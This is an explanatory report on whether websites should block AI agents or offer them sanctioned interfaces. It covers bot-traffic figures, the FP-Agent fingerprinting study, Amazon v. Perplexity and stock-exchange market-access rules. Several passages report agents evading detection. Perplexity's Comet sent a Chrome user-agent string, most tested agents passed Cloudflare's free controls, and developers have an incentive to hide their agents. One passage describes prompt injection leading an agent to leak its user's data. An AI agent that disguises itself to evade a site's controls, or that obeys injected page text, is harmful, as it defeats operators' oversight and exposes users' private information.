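# Sanctioned interfaces for AI agents as an alternative to blocking them

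## Blocking AI agents or giving them an interface of their own

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a product, comparing sellers and paying. The large AI companies now sell agents that do this in a web browser, on the same pages people use. Designers built most of those pages for human visitors, and many sites earn money in ways that depend on a person looking at the screen.

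The operator of a site can detect AI agents and refuse them, or provide a sanctioned interface for them. A sanctioned interface gives programs access while letting the operator know who is calling, limit what they do and hold someone answerable for misuse. It is usually an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to send requests to another. Stock exchanges faced the same choice with trading programs before AI agents existed, as did banks with budgeting apps that log in using customers' passwords, and social networks with outside developers.

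Operators can also combine blocking with an interface for agents. An operator with an excellent API still has to refuse programs that ignore it, so nearly every arrangement includes some blocking. The main disagreement is over how to treat a program that a legitimate user has sent.

### Three kinds of automated visitor

Arguments about "AI bots" often fail to distinguish between programs with different purposes. A delegated agent acts for a particular user and does only what that user has authorised. A search crawler reads pages in advance to build an index, which may later send people to the site. A training scraper copies pages in bulk to train AI models (scraping means using a program to collect data from pages made for human readers). OpenAI runs a separately named program for each purpose: ChatGPT-User fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, OAI-SearchBot feeds its search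 results and GPTBot gathers training text. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, serves both search and training.

The fullest public counts of bot requests come from Cloudflare (2025), which filters traffic for a large part of the web and has a commercial stake because it sells tools for controlling bots. It reported that training scrapers sent up to 32 times as many requests as user-driven bots at that year's peak, and seven to eight times as many as search crawlers. User-driven bots sent the fewest requests of the three groups at the start of the year, but their requests grew more than 21-fold by early December.

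By autumn 2026 the gap looked narrower. Elbeyoglu (2026), in *AI Bot Traffic by Country*, drew the split for October from Cloudflare's public data:

| Declared purpose | Example | Share of AI-bot requests |
|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | 43.6% |
| Search and training together | Googlebot | 39.3% |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | 11.6% |
| Fetching a page for a user | ChatGPT-User | 3.9% |
| Undeclared | smaller bots | 1.5% |

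By these figures, training scrapers send about 11 times as many requests as user-driven bots, or more if part of Googlebot's crawling counts as training. Part of the fall from 32 may come from comparing a monthly average with a yearly peak. Other counts differ. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, which also uses Cloudflare's data, puts training at 52% of crawler requests in June 2026. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, attributes 10.9% of all bot visits to training scrapers and 3.8% to AI assistants, a ratio of less than three to one.

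The share of traffic that comes from bots depends on which requests are counted. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Cloudflare figure of 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, while Elbeyoglu gives 39.3% of all requests in October. The figures probably differ in part because a person's browser loads images and scripts along with each page, while AI bots mostly fetch only the page.

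None of these figures measures delegated agents well. The counts rely largely on the name that a program sends with its requests, and an agent working inside an ordinary browser on its user's laptop typically sends the same name as Chrome. Known Agents' list of the busiest bot types includes types with as little as 0.2% of visits, but not agents that operate a whole browser. Osmonbekov reports an estimate by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, but this does not show their share of all traffic, and the starting point was probably tiny.

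Sites refuse requests from user-driven programs more often than from scrapers. Elbeyoglu, who left out six countries with anomalous data, found that in October 2026 sites refused 34.9% of requests made to answer a user's question, compared with 18.1% of training requests and 5.5% of requests from crawlers like Googlebot. Some of the refused requests may have come from impostors using ChatGPT's name, which a filter should stop. Still, default settings are moving toward blocking agents. Cloudflare (2026) announced that from 15 September it would block both training bots and agents on pages with advertisements at newly enrolled sites, unless the owner chose otherwise. Its "Agent" class covers chatbots that fetch a page as well as agents that operate a browser.

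### How sites keep programs out

The oldest method is robots.txt, a text file in which a site owner lists which programs may read which pages. Each crawler's operator decides whether to comply, and Cloudflare compares the file to a "keep out" sign. Of 4,409 such files in Elbeyoglu's data, 549 barred GPTBot from the entire site and only 15 barred Googlebot. Known Agents reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time, though it can only count bots it recognises. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites studies in which AI bots complied selectively or ignored the file.

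An operator who wants enforcement has to examine the requests themselves. Each request carries a network address, and operators can block the addresses of known crawlers. This works when a crawler's owner publishes its addresses, but it does little about an agent on a user's own computer, because the agent and the user share an address and blocking the agent would also block the user.

CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Srinivasan (2026) notes in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that AI systems can now solve many of the image-based ones, while people still have to stop and do them. In *Block the abuse, not the future* (joost.blog), one site owner complains that paying customers face a CAPTCHA before they can read the page they came for.

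Fingerprinting combines many small details to distinguish one visitor from another. A browser fingerprint consists of settings that a page can read, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. A behavioural fingerprint records how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

These filters also block harmless programs. For *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 popular sites with four set-ups of the automated browsers that researchers use to study web privacy and security. One set-up was blocked at 15% of sites and the others at 7%, and the team attributed 82% of all blocks to bot detection. Every visit was automated, so these rates don't measure how often filters block people.

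Vendors also designed their detection products for a web with two kinds of visitor, humans and bots. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), detection still makes only this distinction for agents that do not declare themselves. This is little help to an operator who wants to serve a shopper's agent but not a ticket tout's script, because the tools label both "bot".

### The FP-Agent experiment

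Wang and colleagues tested whether a finer distinction is possible. They built a website and had seven agents do three tasks there: book a flight, fill a shopping basket, and read a forum thread and post a reply. Five of the agents were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two were open-source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent made 1,000 attempts. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 records. The team extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each human and agent record. They trained a classifier on 80% of the records to identify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents, and tested it on the rest.

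They scored the classifier by F1, which is 2PR/(P + R). For Comet, for example, the precision P is the share of "Comet" labels that are correct, and the recall R is the share of Comet's visits that get the label. A perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone, 0.9994 with behaviour alone, and 1.0 with both.

The browser score was weak because the classifier confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which produced identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. They were easy to tell apart by their behaviour. The students left about 120 milliseconds between keystrokes on average, with wide variation, while none of the agents that typed key by key averaged more than 10. The students' pointers travelled across the page, while the agents' pointers appeared directly on whatever they clicked.

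The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set held only about 109 human records, a fifth of 546. When a classifier makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, or 2.8% here. At that rate, a shop with a million human visits a day would wrongly flag about 28,000 of them. The true rate may be far lower, but this sample is too small to establish that. The calculation also assumes independent trials, and repeated attempts by the same students are not really independent.

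When the team trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score using behaviour alone fell to 0.80 on the forum, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flights. Adding browser features kept the score above 0.93. That may overstate how well the method works, because the training and test data came from the same machines, and Wang and colleagues had found that an agent's browser fingerprint largely reflects the machine it runs on.

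The classifier also has categories for only seven agents. Its accuracy took about one minute to level off with both sets of features and about three with behaviour alone, by which point most of the agents had finished the job. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race because the agents they tested did not actively try to hide, and later ones may behave more like people.

For comparison, the team switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The team did not test the paid product, which may do better. The seventh agent, Manus, is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the filter probably caught it because it identified itself. If the filter mainly stops agents that identify themselves, it gives developers a reason to hide what their agents are.

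### What a sanctioned interface consists of

A sanctioned interface has four parts: identity, conditions of admission, limits and accountability.

Identity means that the program presents a credential the operator can check, such as a secret key the operator issued or a cryptographic signature on each request. The credential may identify the company behind the agent, the user who sent it, or both. The difference matters for liability because, as Srinivasan points out, proof that a request comes from a particular AI company does not show which customer authorised it.

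Conditions of admission determine who can get a credential. An operator might give one to anybody with an email address, or only to firms that pass a technical test, sign a contract or pay a fee. Much of an operator's power to exclude others comes from these conditions, since it can write ones that a competitor will never meet.

Limits cover what a program may read or do, and how fast. A cap on speed is called a rate limit, and a common way to set one is the token-bucket rule. For example, a bucket might hold at most 20 tokens and gain 2 a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the server refuses requests until another token arrives. A program that has been idle can therefore send a burst of 20 requests and after that 2 a second. In any T seconds it can send at most 20 + 2T requests, or 140 in a minute. This limit would not slow an agent comparing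 a dozen keyboards, but a scraper copying 100,000 pages would need almost 14 hours.

The rule works best with reliable identity, because the operator needs a separate bucket for each caller. An operator who counts by network address instead may mistake an office full of people for one program sending too many requests. On the open web, sites still slow programs down much less often than they block them. In Elbeyoglu's figures for October 2026, sites answered 2.8% of AI-bot requests with the code for "too many requests" and 17.1% with the code for "forbidden".

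Accountability requires records that tie each action to a credential, and a person or firm responsible for misuse. It also requires the ability to revoke a program's permission. Revocation stops one program and leaves the rest running, which a ban on all agents cannot do, but it does little if the offender can quickly get a new credential. Many real interfaces lack at least one of these parts. For example, the operator of a public data feed with no registration can slow callers down but has nobody to contact when something goes wrong.

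### Reasons for blocking and for channelling

Server load is the most obvious reason to block AI agents. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, a non-profit that publishes water-quality data for New York State. The institute had an open data policy, but AI crawlers slowed its server for human visitors. For an organisation of that size, a filter is probably also cheaper than building and staffing an API.

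Bots also threaten advertising revenue. "Bots don't click on ads," Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said (The Washington Times, 2026). By Cloudflare's count, Anthropic's bots made between 25,000 and 100,000 page requests for every visitor that Anthropic's services sent back for much of 2025, while Google's ratio stayed between about 3 and 30. Those numbers mostly concern crawlers and scrapers. A delegated agent that buys something brings the shop revenue, but it may skip the sponsored listings and suggestions. Srinivasan argues that the shop then loses "experiential control", the power to shape how users come across products, and sees this control at stake in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet shopping agent.

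Operators have a stronger claim when it comes to fraud and security, because the harm also falls on users. Wang and colleagues note that the abilities that make agents useful also help with trying out stolen passwords in bulk and buying up scarce goods for resale. An agent used for legitimate purposes can also do damage if text on a malicious page hijacks it (a prompt injection) and leads it to give away its user's private information. A bank or shop could then receive instructions that its customer never intended, sent from the customer's own account.

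Finally, some sites exist so that people can meet other people. All seven agents in the FP-Agent experiment posted their forum reply. Even when an agent is identified, rate-limited and accountable, its replies are not what forum members came for, and no interface design can change that. The operator can only keep agents out or let them read but not post.

Detection errors make blocking more harmful as more people use agents. A filter that cannot distinguish a customer's agent from a scraper turns away the customer, and a stricter filter blocks more people along with the programs. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could also give ordinary people help that mainly the wealthy can buy today, such as negotiating terms, disputing unfair charges or handling complicated paperwork. They conclude that anyone entitled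 to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it for them. This benefit is still largely a forecast, and it depends on agents serving their users faithfully, which Pattison and colleagues call a central unsolved challenge.

Giving agents their own interface also makes their conduct traceable. When a program misbehaves under a known credential, a site's operator can find the firm responsible and revoke its access, which isn't possible when an agent passes for a person. This helps only with programs that use the interface. joost.blog predicts that "the agent traffic worth having will use the door", which seems plausible for a shopping agent whose maker has a reputation to protect, but someone running a scraper has no reason to register if they expect to be refused. Srinivasan argues for identifying agents but concedes that if a handful of identity providers decide which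 agents may use the web, they could become a cartel that shuts out hobbyists and small developers.

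## Amazon v. Perplexity: a retailer tries to keep a shopping agent out

Perplexity, an AI start-up, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity under anti-hacking laws to keep the Assistant out of its store. It won an injunction in March 2026 but lost it in August, when an appeals court held that the shopper, not Perplexity, was using Amazon's computers. Six weeks later Amazon blocked another company's agent by technical means, which the ruling had left it free to do.

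### From a warning to an injunction

The two companies first clashed in November 2024 over Buy with Pro, a feature that let Perplexity's paying subscribers order from Amazon through Prime accounts Perplexity managed. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms, then broke that agreement. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon also told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it objected again once the Assistant started shopping there.

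Judge Milan Smith (2026) later explained for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that the dispute centered on the "user-agent string", the name that a program sends with its requests. Perplexity chose not to send one that would reveal the Assistant. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser", identify its agents as Amazon's Conditions of Use require, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Perplexity had a reason to refuse, since a string that identified the Assistant would also have let Amazon block it. The companies still disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon briefly blocked the Assistant.

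Amazon sued within days. It argued that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", while Perplexity called the legal threats bullying (Insurance Journal, 2025).

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the whole case. Chesney had earlier indicated that it was a close call. The judge reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, not just the customer's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon accounts and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court paused it on the day it was due to start, so it never took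 effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### How the Assistant shops

Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to find a keyboard on Amazon for under $80.

1. Comet, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it, just as Chrome would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
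3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send back an instruction, such as which search result to open.
4. Comet carries out the instruction on the user's computer, which sends Amazon a new request.

The cycle repeats until the Assistant has finished. Amazon's servers exchange messages only with the user's computer, but whatever appears on the screen, including private account information, can reach Perplexity, and Perplexity's servers choose the clicks. Smith took the clearest description of this arrangement from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organisations. Both sides broadly accepted these facts and argued about which mattered.

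### Why the court held that the user does the accessing

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), first enacted in 1984, is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets a company sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it had,
3. obtained information by doing so,
4. took that information from a "protected computer", a term that includes any computer used in interstate commerce, and
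5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Chesney found sufficient loss because Amazon's employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the result on 4 August. Smith's opinion concerns the first element. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word covers people and companies but not software, so the Assistant could not itself be the one accessing Amazon's computers. The remaining question was whether Perplexity had accessed them through the Assistant. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or some part of it. Smith reasoned that Perplexity does not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions, and that the user enters them with the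 Assistant's help.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who switched on the Assistant might be guilty of helping. The panel doubted that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

Amazon's second claim rested on a California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That law defines access more broadly, so that causing a computer to process data can count. The broader definition made no difference, because the law still applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and the panel had already concluded that this person was the user.

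The panel decided the case on access, so it did not rule on authorisation, the issue on which Chesney had sided with Amazon. It is therefore still unsettled whose permission counts when a customer allows a shopping agent but the shop does not.

The panel's test depends on which machine contacts Amazon and gives little weight to which machine makes the decisions. This has some merit, because if a friend on the phone tells you which link to click, you are still the one using the website. The comparison is weaker when the user types one sentence and leaves the room while Perplexity's servers choose every click. Amazon made roughly this argument, noting that Perplexity had said the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper". Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Smith did not fully adopt either account and wrote that the answer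 might change on different facts if Perplexity had more control.

### Amazon's objections and the replies

To get an injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer harm that money could not repair, that the balance of hardship favoured it, and that the order would serve the public. Its evidence of harm was thin. It cited researchers who had found security weaknesses in Comet, but Perplexity replied that it had dealt with these and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon. Amazon also argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and so damage customers' goodwill. Smith found this too abstract, partly because it is unclear how much customers would blame an assistant they had chosen to use.

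That finding covers only what Amazon had proved by March 2026. Prompt injection remains a risk when agents operate inside customers' accounts, and a shop that can't tell an agent from its customer can't limit or suspend the agent alone. Amazon's demand for disclosure is therefore reasonable, but its position is weakened because it offered to block Perplexity's agent once disclosed, rather than give it any form of access.

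Control of the store may matter more to Amazon than security does. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, the Assistant doesn't show users Amazon's sponsored products and recommendations. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to "bombard" users with advertisements and hold back competitors to its own AI tools (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. It could have both a real security concern and a commercial motive, and the opinion doesn't separate the two.

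The civil-liberties groups were more worried about the law than about Perplexity. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of both statutes, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. EFF welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct because users operate the tool. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs.

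The panel also found that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and burden a product on which Perplexity had spent heavily. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

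### Earlier cases on programs and websites

US courts had been deciding disputes between websites and other companies' programs for 25 years, and the outcomes had depended heavily on how each program accessed the site.

| Case | What the program did | What contacted the site | Result for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000) | Copied auction listings in bulk | Developer's servers | Won an injunction for trespass |
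| Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016) | Sent invitations through members' accounts | Developer's servers | Won under the CFAA |
| hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022) | Scraped public profiles | Developer's servers | Lost under the CFAA, later won on contract |
| Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) | Recorded what users saw on Facebook | User's browser | Lost under the CFAA on this program |
| Amazon v. Perplexity (2026) | Shopped in customers' accounts | User's browser | Lost its CFAA injunction |

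*Power Ventures* was Amazon's best precedent. Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. During a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' Facebook friends, and it carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable in 2016. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) takes the case to mean that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords. Amazon had likewise sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. Smith answered that the court in *Power Ventures* had analysed only permission and had assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers.

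That distinction does not overturn *Power Ventures*. An agent that logs in from its developer's data centre with a customer's password would closely resemble Power's service, as would Buy with Pro, in which Perplexity managed the accounts itself.

The data firm hiQ scraped LinkedIn profiles that anyone could see without logging in. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data is not access "without authorization" under the CFAA, which gives little help to an agent working inside a password-protected account. LinkedIn's later success under contract law is more useful to Amazon. When the case returned to the lower court, the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. hiQ then accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

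*eBay v. Bidder's Edge* rested on a much older theory, trespass to chattels, which protects movable property such as a server from interference. Bidder's Edge let shoppers search several auction sites at once, and sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day to do so, between 1% and 2% of eBay's traffic. The two companies could not agree on a licence because eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search only when a user asked for something, while Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in advance. eBay then blocked the network addresses Bidder's Edge was using, and Bidder's Edge got round the block by using other machines. A federal court in California granted eBay an injunction, largely because it thought other companies would copy Bidder's Edge and the combined load would slow the site.

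In 2003 California's Supreme Court narrowed the trespass theory in *Intel v. Hamidi*, holding that electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage a computer or impair its operation. An agent on one shopper's laptop puts about as much load on a site as the shopper would, and Smith's opinion discusses no harm to Amazon from server load. A trespass claim against Comet would therefore need evidence of damage or impairment, which Amazon has not yet produced. In 1999 eBay was willing to license searches made only when a user asked for them, which is close to what a delegated agent does now.

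### What the ruling leaves open

Smith wrote that the panel was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The decision addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win under two statutes on the evidence gathered so far. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the opinion in saying that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

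Amazon's most obvious remaining option is contract law. The panel wrote in a footnote that the outcome does not stop Amazon from regulating access through the terms of service that its users accept. But those terms mainly bind Amazon's customers, and suing them would risk their goodwill. To win a claim against Perplexity over these terms, Amazon would have to show either that Perplexity itself had accepted them or that it had wrongfully led customers to break them. Acceptance may be easier to show for the accounts Perplexity managed under Buy with Pro. The panel also declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass.

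In remarks following McCarthy's (2026) post, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, sees a precedent for such claims in a case Ticketmaster won in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers quickly buy scarce seats. As Goldman reads the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG helped by relaying their requests through many network addresses. He expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's developer does, and fears that the point at which the developer becomes responsible will be hard to identify and expensive to litigate. He also doubts that there is an easy policy answer, because site operators need legal backing against hostile programs but tend to claim more of it than they need.

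Developers are in a weaker legal position if they run agents on their own servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents carry more risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay, and Ropes & Gray give similar advice. A developer could gain a much stronger defence by moving the browser from its data centre to the customer's laptop, without changing what the agent reads or buys. Developers therefore have a legal reason to run agents on customers' computers, where they are harder to detect.

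The panel decided only that Perplexity was probably not breaking two computer-crime laws. It did not require Amazon to let the Assistant in, so Amazon may still use any technical barrier it can build.

### Whether retailers respond with an interface or a stronger block

In principle, losing a legal remedy against hidden agents should make a sanctioned interface more attractive to retailers. Before August, a developer that hid its agent risked an injunction under the CFAA. Now, at least in the western states, a developer whose hidden agent runs on the user's computer mainly risks contract and tort claims, while an agent that identifies itself may lose access at once. A retailer that wants agents to identify themselves therefore has to offer developers something in return, such as reliable access.

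Amazon has so far chosen to block shopping agents. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, a new AI agent from Meta, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of the store (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

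The Muse block also shows that a large retailer can detect at least some agents that do not identify themselves. It is weaker evidence of what detection would cost other retailers, because few have Amazon's engineering resources.

On the Monday after the block began, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin describes both the block and the amended complaint as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. The new accusation could still matter for the CFAA claim if it concerns how Perplexity's servers control the Assistant, because the panel expressly said that new facts could lead to a different result.

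Amazon argues publicly that an app offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents to food-delivery apps, which work with restaurants. The comparison has some force when an agent's maker sells a shopping service and profits from another company's stock and logistics. It fits less well when a customer already has an account and only wants help using it, since nobody needs a restaurant's consent to send a friend to collect dinner. Hendrickson's principle would also apply to Amazon itself, which has been testing a feature called Buy For Me that purchases goods from other companies' websites (PPC Land, *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*).

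Other retailers had set their policies on shopping agents before the August ruling, so the ruling cannot explain them. eBay changed its user agreement, effective February 2026, to forbid "buy-for-me" agents and similar automated ordering without its permission. Etsy and Walmart instead made deals with OpenAI in autumn 2025 to sell through ChatGPT. Those deals give access to a partner the retailer chose, not to any agent that meets published conditions. Amazon may want similar deals. In August 2025 it barred several large AI companies' agents in its robots.txt file, but two months later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it was "having conversations" with possible agent partners.

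Law firms' advice after the ruling also leaned towards blocking. Ropes & Gray told site operators to rewrite their terms to cover AI agents and to strengthen bot detection, rate limits and user-agent requirements. Cooley pointed them to their terms of service. Neither firm suggested building an interface for agents.

The ruling seems to have changed how retailers exclude agents more than whether they are willing to admit them. Their willingness probably depends more on what they get in exchange for access. A technical interface does not replace the advertising revenue that a retailer loses when an agent does the shopping. Bishop (2026) writes in *Amazon’s fight with Meta* that it is still unsettled how money will change hands between the big platforms, whether they can agree on rules, and whether shoppers want agents at all. US law currently leaves the companies to bargain over terms themselves,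 though a bill in the Senate would create a duty to provide an interface.

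## How stock exchanges admit trading programs

US law allows only registered brokers to become members of a stock exchange, so an investment fund that wants to trade with its own software must send each order with a broker's identifying code. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under that code. Amazon and Perplexity disputed whether the customer or the developer was using Amazon's store. An exchange can avoid such a dispute because it always has a broker to hold responsible.

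By 2010 brokers offered customers several ways to send orders to an exchange. With direct market access, the customer's orders passed through the broker's own systems. With sponsored access, they went straight to the exchange. Some brokers ran no checks at all on sponsored orders, which the industry called unfiltered or "naked" access. Customers liked sponsored access because it was fast and cheap and helped keep their strategies secret.

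The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned naked access in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which contains the rule and the SEC's reasons for it, gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker would be liable for the trades but might not know about them. Some brokers had accepted their customers' assurances that suitable controls existed.

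Naked access therefore had an identified caller and an accountable firm, but no limits. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, compared it to lending your car to a friend who has no licence. Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013) reproduces her statement.

### The checks an order has to pass

Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to run automatic tests on every order before it reaches the exchange. *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes naked access, in which a customer's orders skip these checks, as effectively prohibited. The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen them, though it may assign some of them to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its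 chief executive must certify that the system complies.

Suppose a fund has a credit limit of $1 million with its broker and no open orders. Its program sends an order to buy 50,000 shares at $30. The broker's system might run these checks:

1. Does the fund have permission to use this connection?
2. Has the exchange halted trading in the stock, or do any rules bar the fund from buying it?
3. Is $30 close to the current market price, is the size plausible, and is the order different from the ones just before it?
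4. Would the order take the fund over its credit limit?

The order is worth 50,000 × $30 = $1.5 million. Even if it passes every other check, it fails the credit check, and the exchange never receives it.

The fund's program might then split the purchase into five orders of 10,000 shares, worth $300,000 each. The first three would pass, but the fourth would raise the total from $900,000 to $1.2 million, so the broker's system would reject it even if none of the first three had traded yet. The SEC insisted on counting orders when the customer sends them because a fast program can build up a huge exposure before the first trades are reported. Some commenters objected that this method would overstate the risk, since many strategies cancel most of their orders. The SEC let brokers discount open orders if they have a sound model for estimating how many are likely to trade. A broker whose records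 show that only half of such orders trade could count the three open ones as $450,000, so the fourth would pass.

A broker can also divide the limit among exchanges. With five exchanges, the fund would have $200,000 at each, and the broker could not use money left unspent at one exchange to justify raising the cap at another. Even a single order for 10,000 shares would then fail.

A credit limit misses some errors. The SEC gives the example of someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000, so only a check of the price against the market would catch the mistake. Repeated orders are harder to judge, since a program may have good reason to send the same order twice. Commenters warned that a crude test would block legitimate trades. The SEC set no numbers for these checks and expects each broker to choose limits that fit its customers.

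Several commenters wanted exchanges to run the checks instead, because an exchange could treat every order on its market alike. The SEC allowed exchanges to add their own checks but kept the main duty on brokers. That seems right for credit limits at least, because a broker can know a customer's finances and the customer's orders on every market, while an exchange sees only the orders on its own market.

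The European Union spreads the duties more widely. Its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs, set limits and have a kill switch, a control that cancels a trader's open orders at once. Brokers that give customers electronic access must vet and monitor those customers, and the directive forbids access without controls. Trading venues must give members a place to test their algorithms. They must also be able to slow the flow of orders, halt trading when prices move sharply, and limit how many orders a member sends for each completed trade.

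### What the ban did to the cost of trading

Checking orders takes time, and some of the brokers' customers competed on speed. Adam Afshar, who ran a trading firm built on AI, warned of "a two-tier market" in which brokers trade faster than their customers, according to Markets Media. The checks slowed orders, but they also seem to have made trading cheaper.

The reason lies in how market makers, firms that offer to both buy and sell the same stock, earn their money. They profit from the spread, which is the gap between their two prices. Their offers supply much of a market's liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price. Suppose a stock's midpoint, halfway between the best buying and selling prices, is $20.00 and a market maker offers to sell at $20.01. News then raises the value of the shares to $20.05. If a fast program buys at $20.01 before the market maker can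 change its offer, the market maker loses four cents a share.

In general, if someone buys at price *p* when the midpoint is *m*, and the midpoint a few seconds later is *m′*, then

*p* − *m* = (*m′* − *m*) + (*p* − *m′*).

The amount a buyer pays above the midpoint, a measure of the effective spread, equals the price impact plus the realised spread. The price impact is the amount by which the price moves against the market maker, and the realised spread is what the market maker keeps. In the example, the buyer pays 1 cent above the midpoint and the price moves 5 cents against the market maker, who loses 4 cents. Market makers that often lose money this way have to charge everybody a wider spread. If slower programs catch fewer outdated offers, price impact should fall and market makers can charge less.

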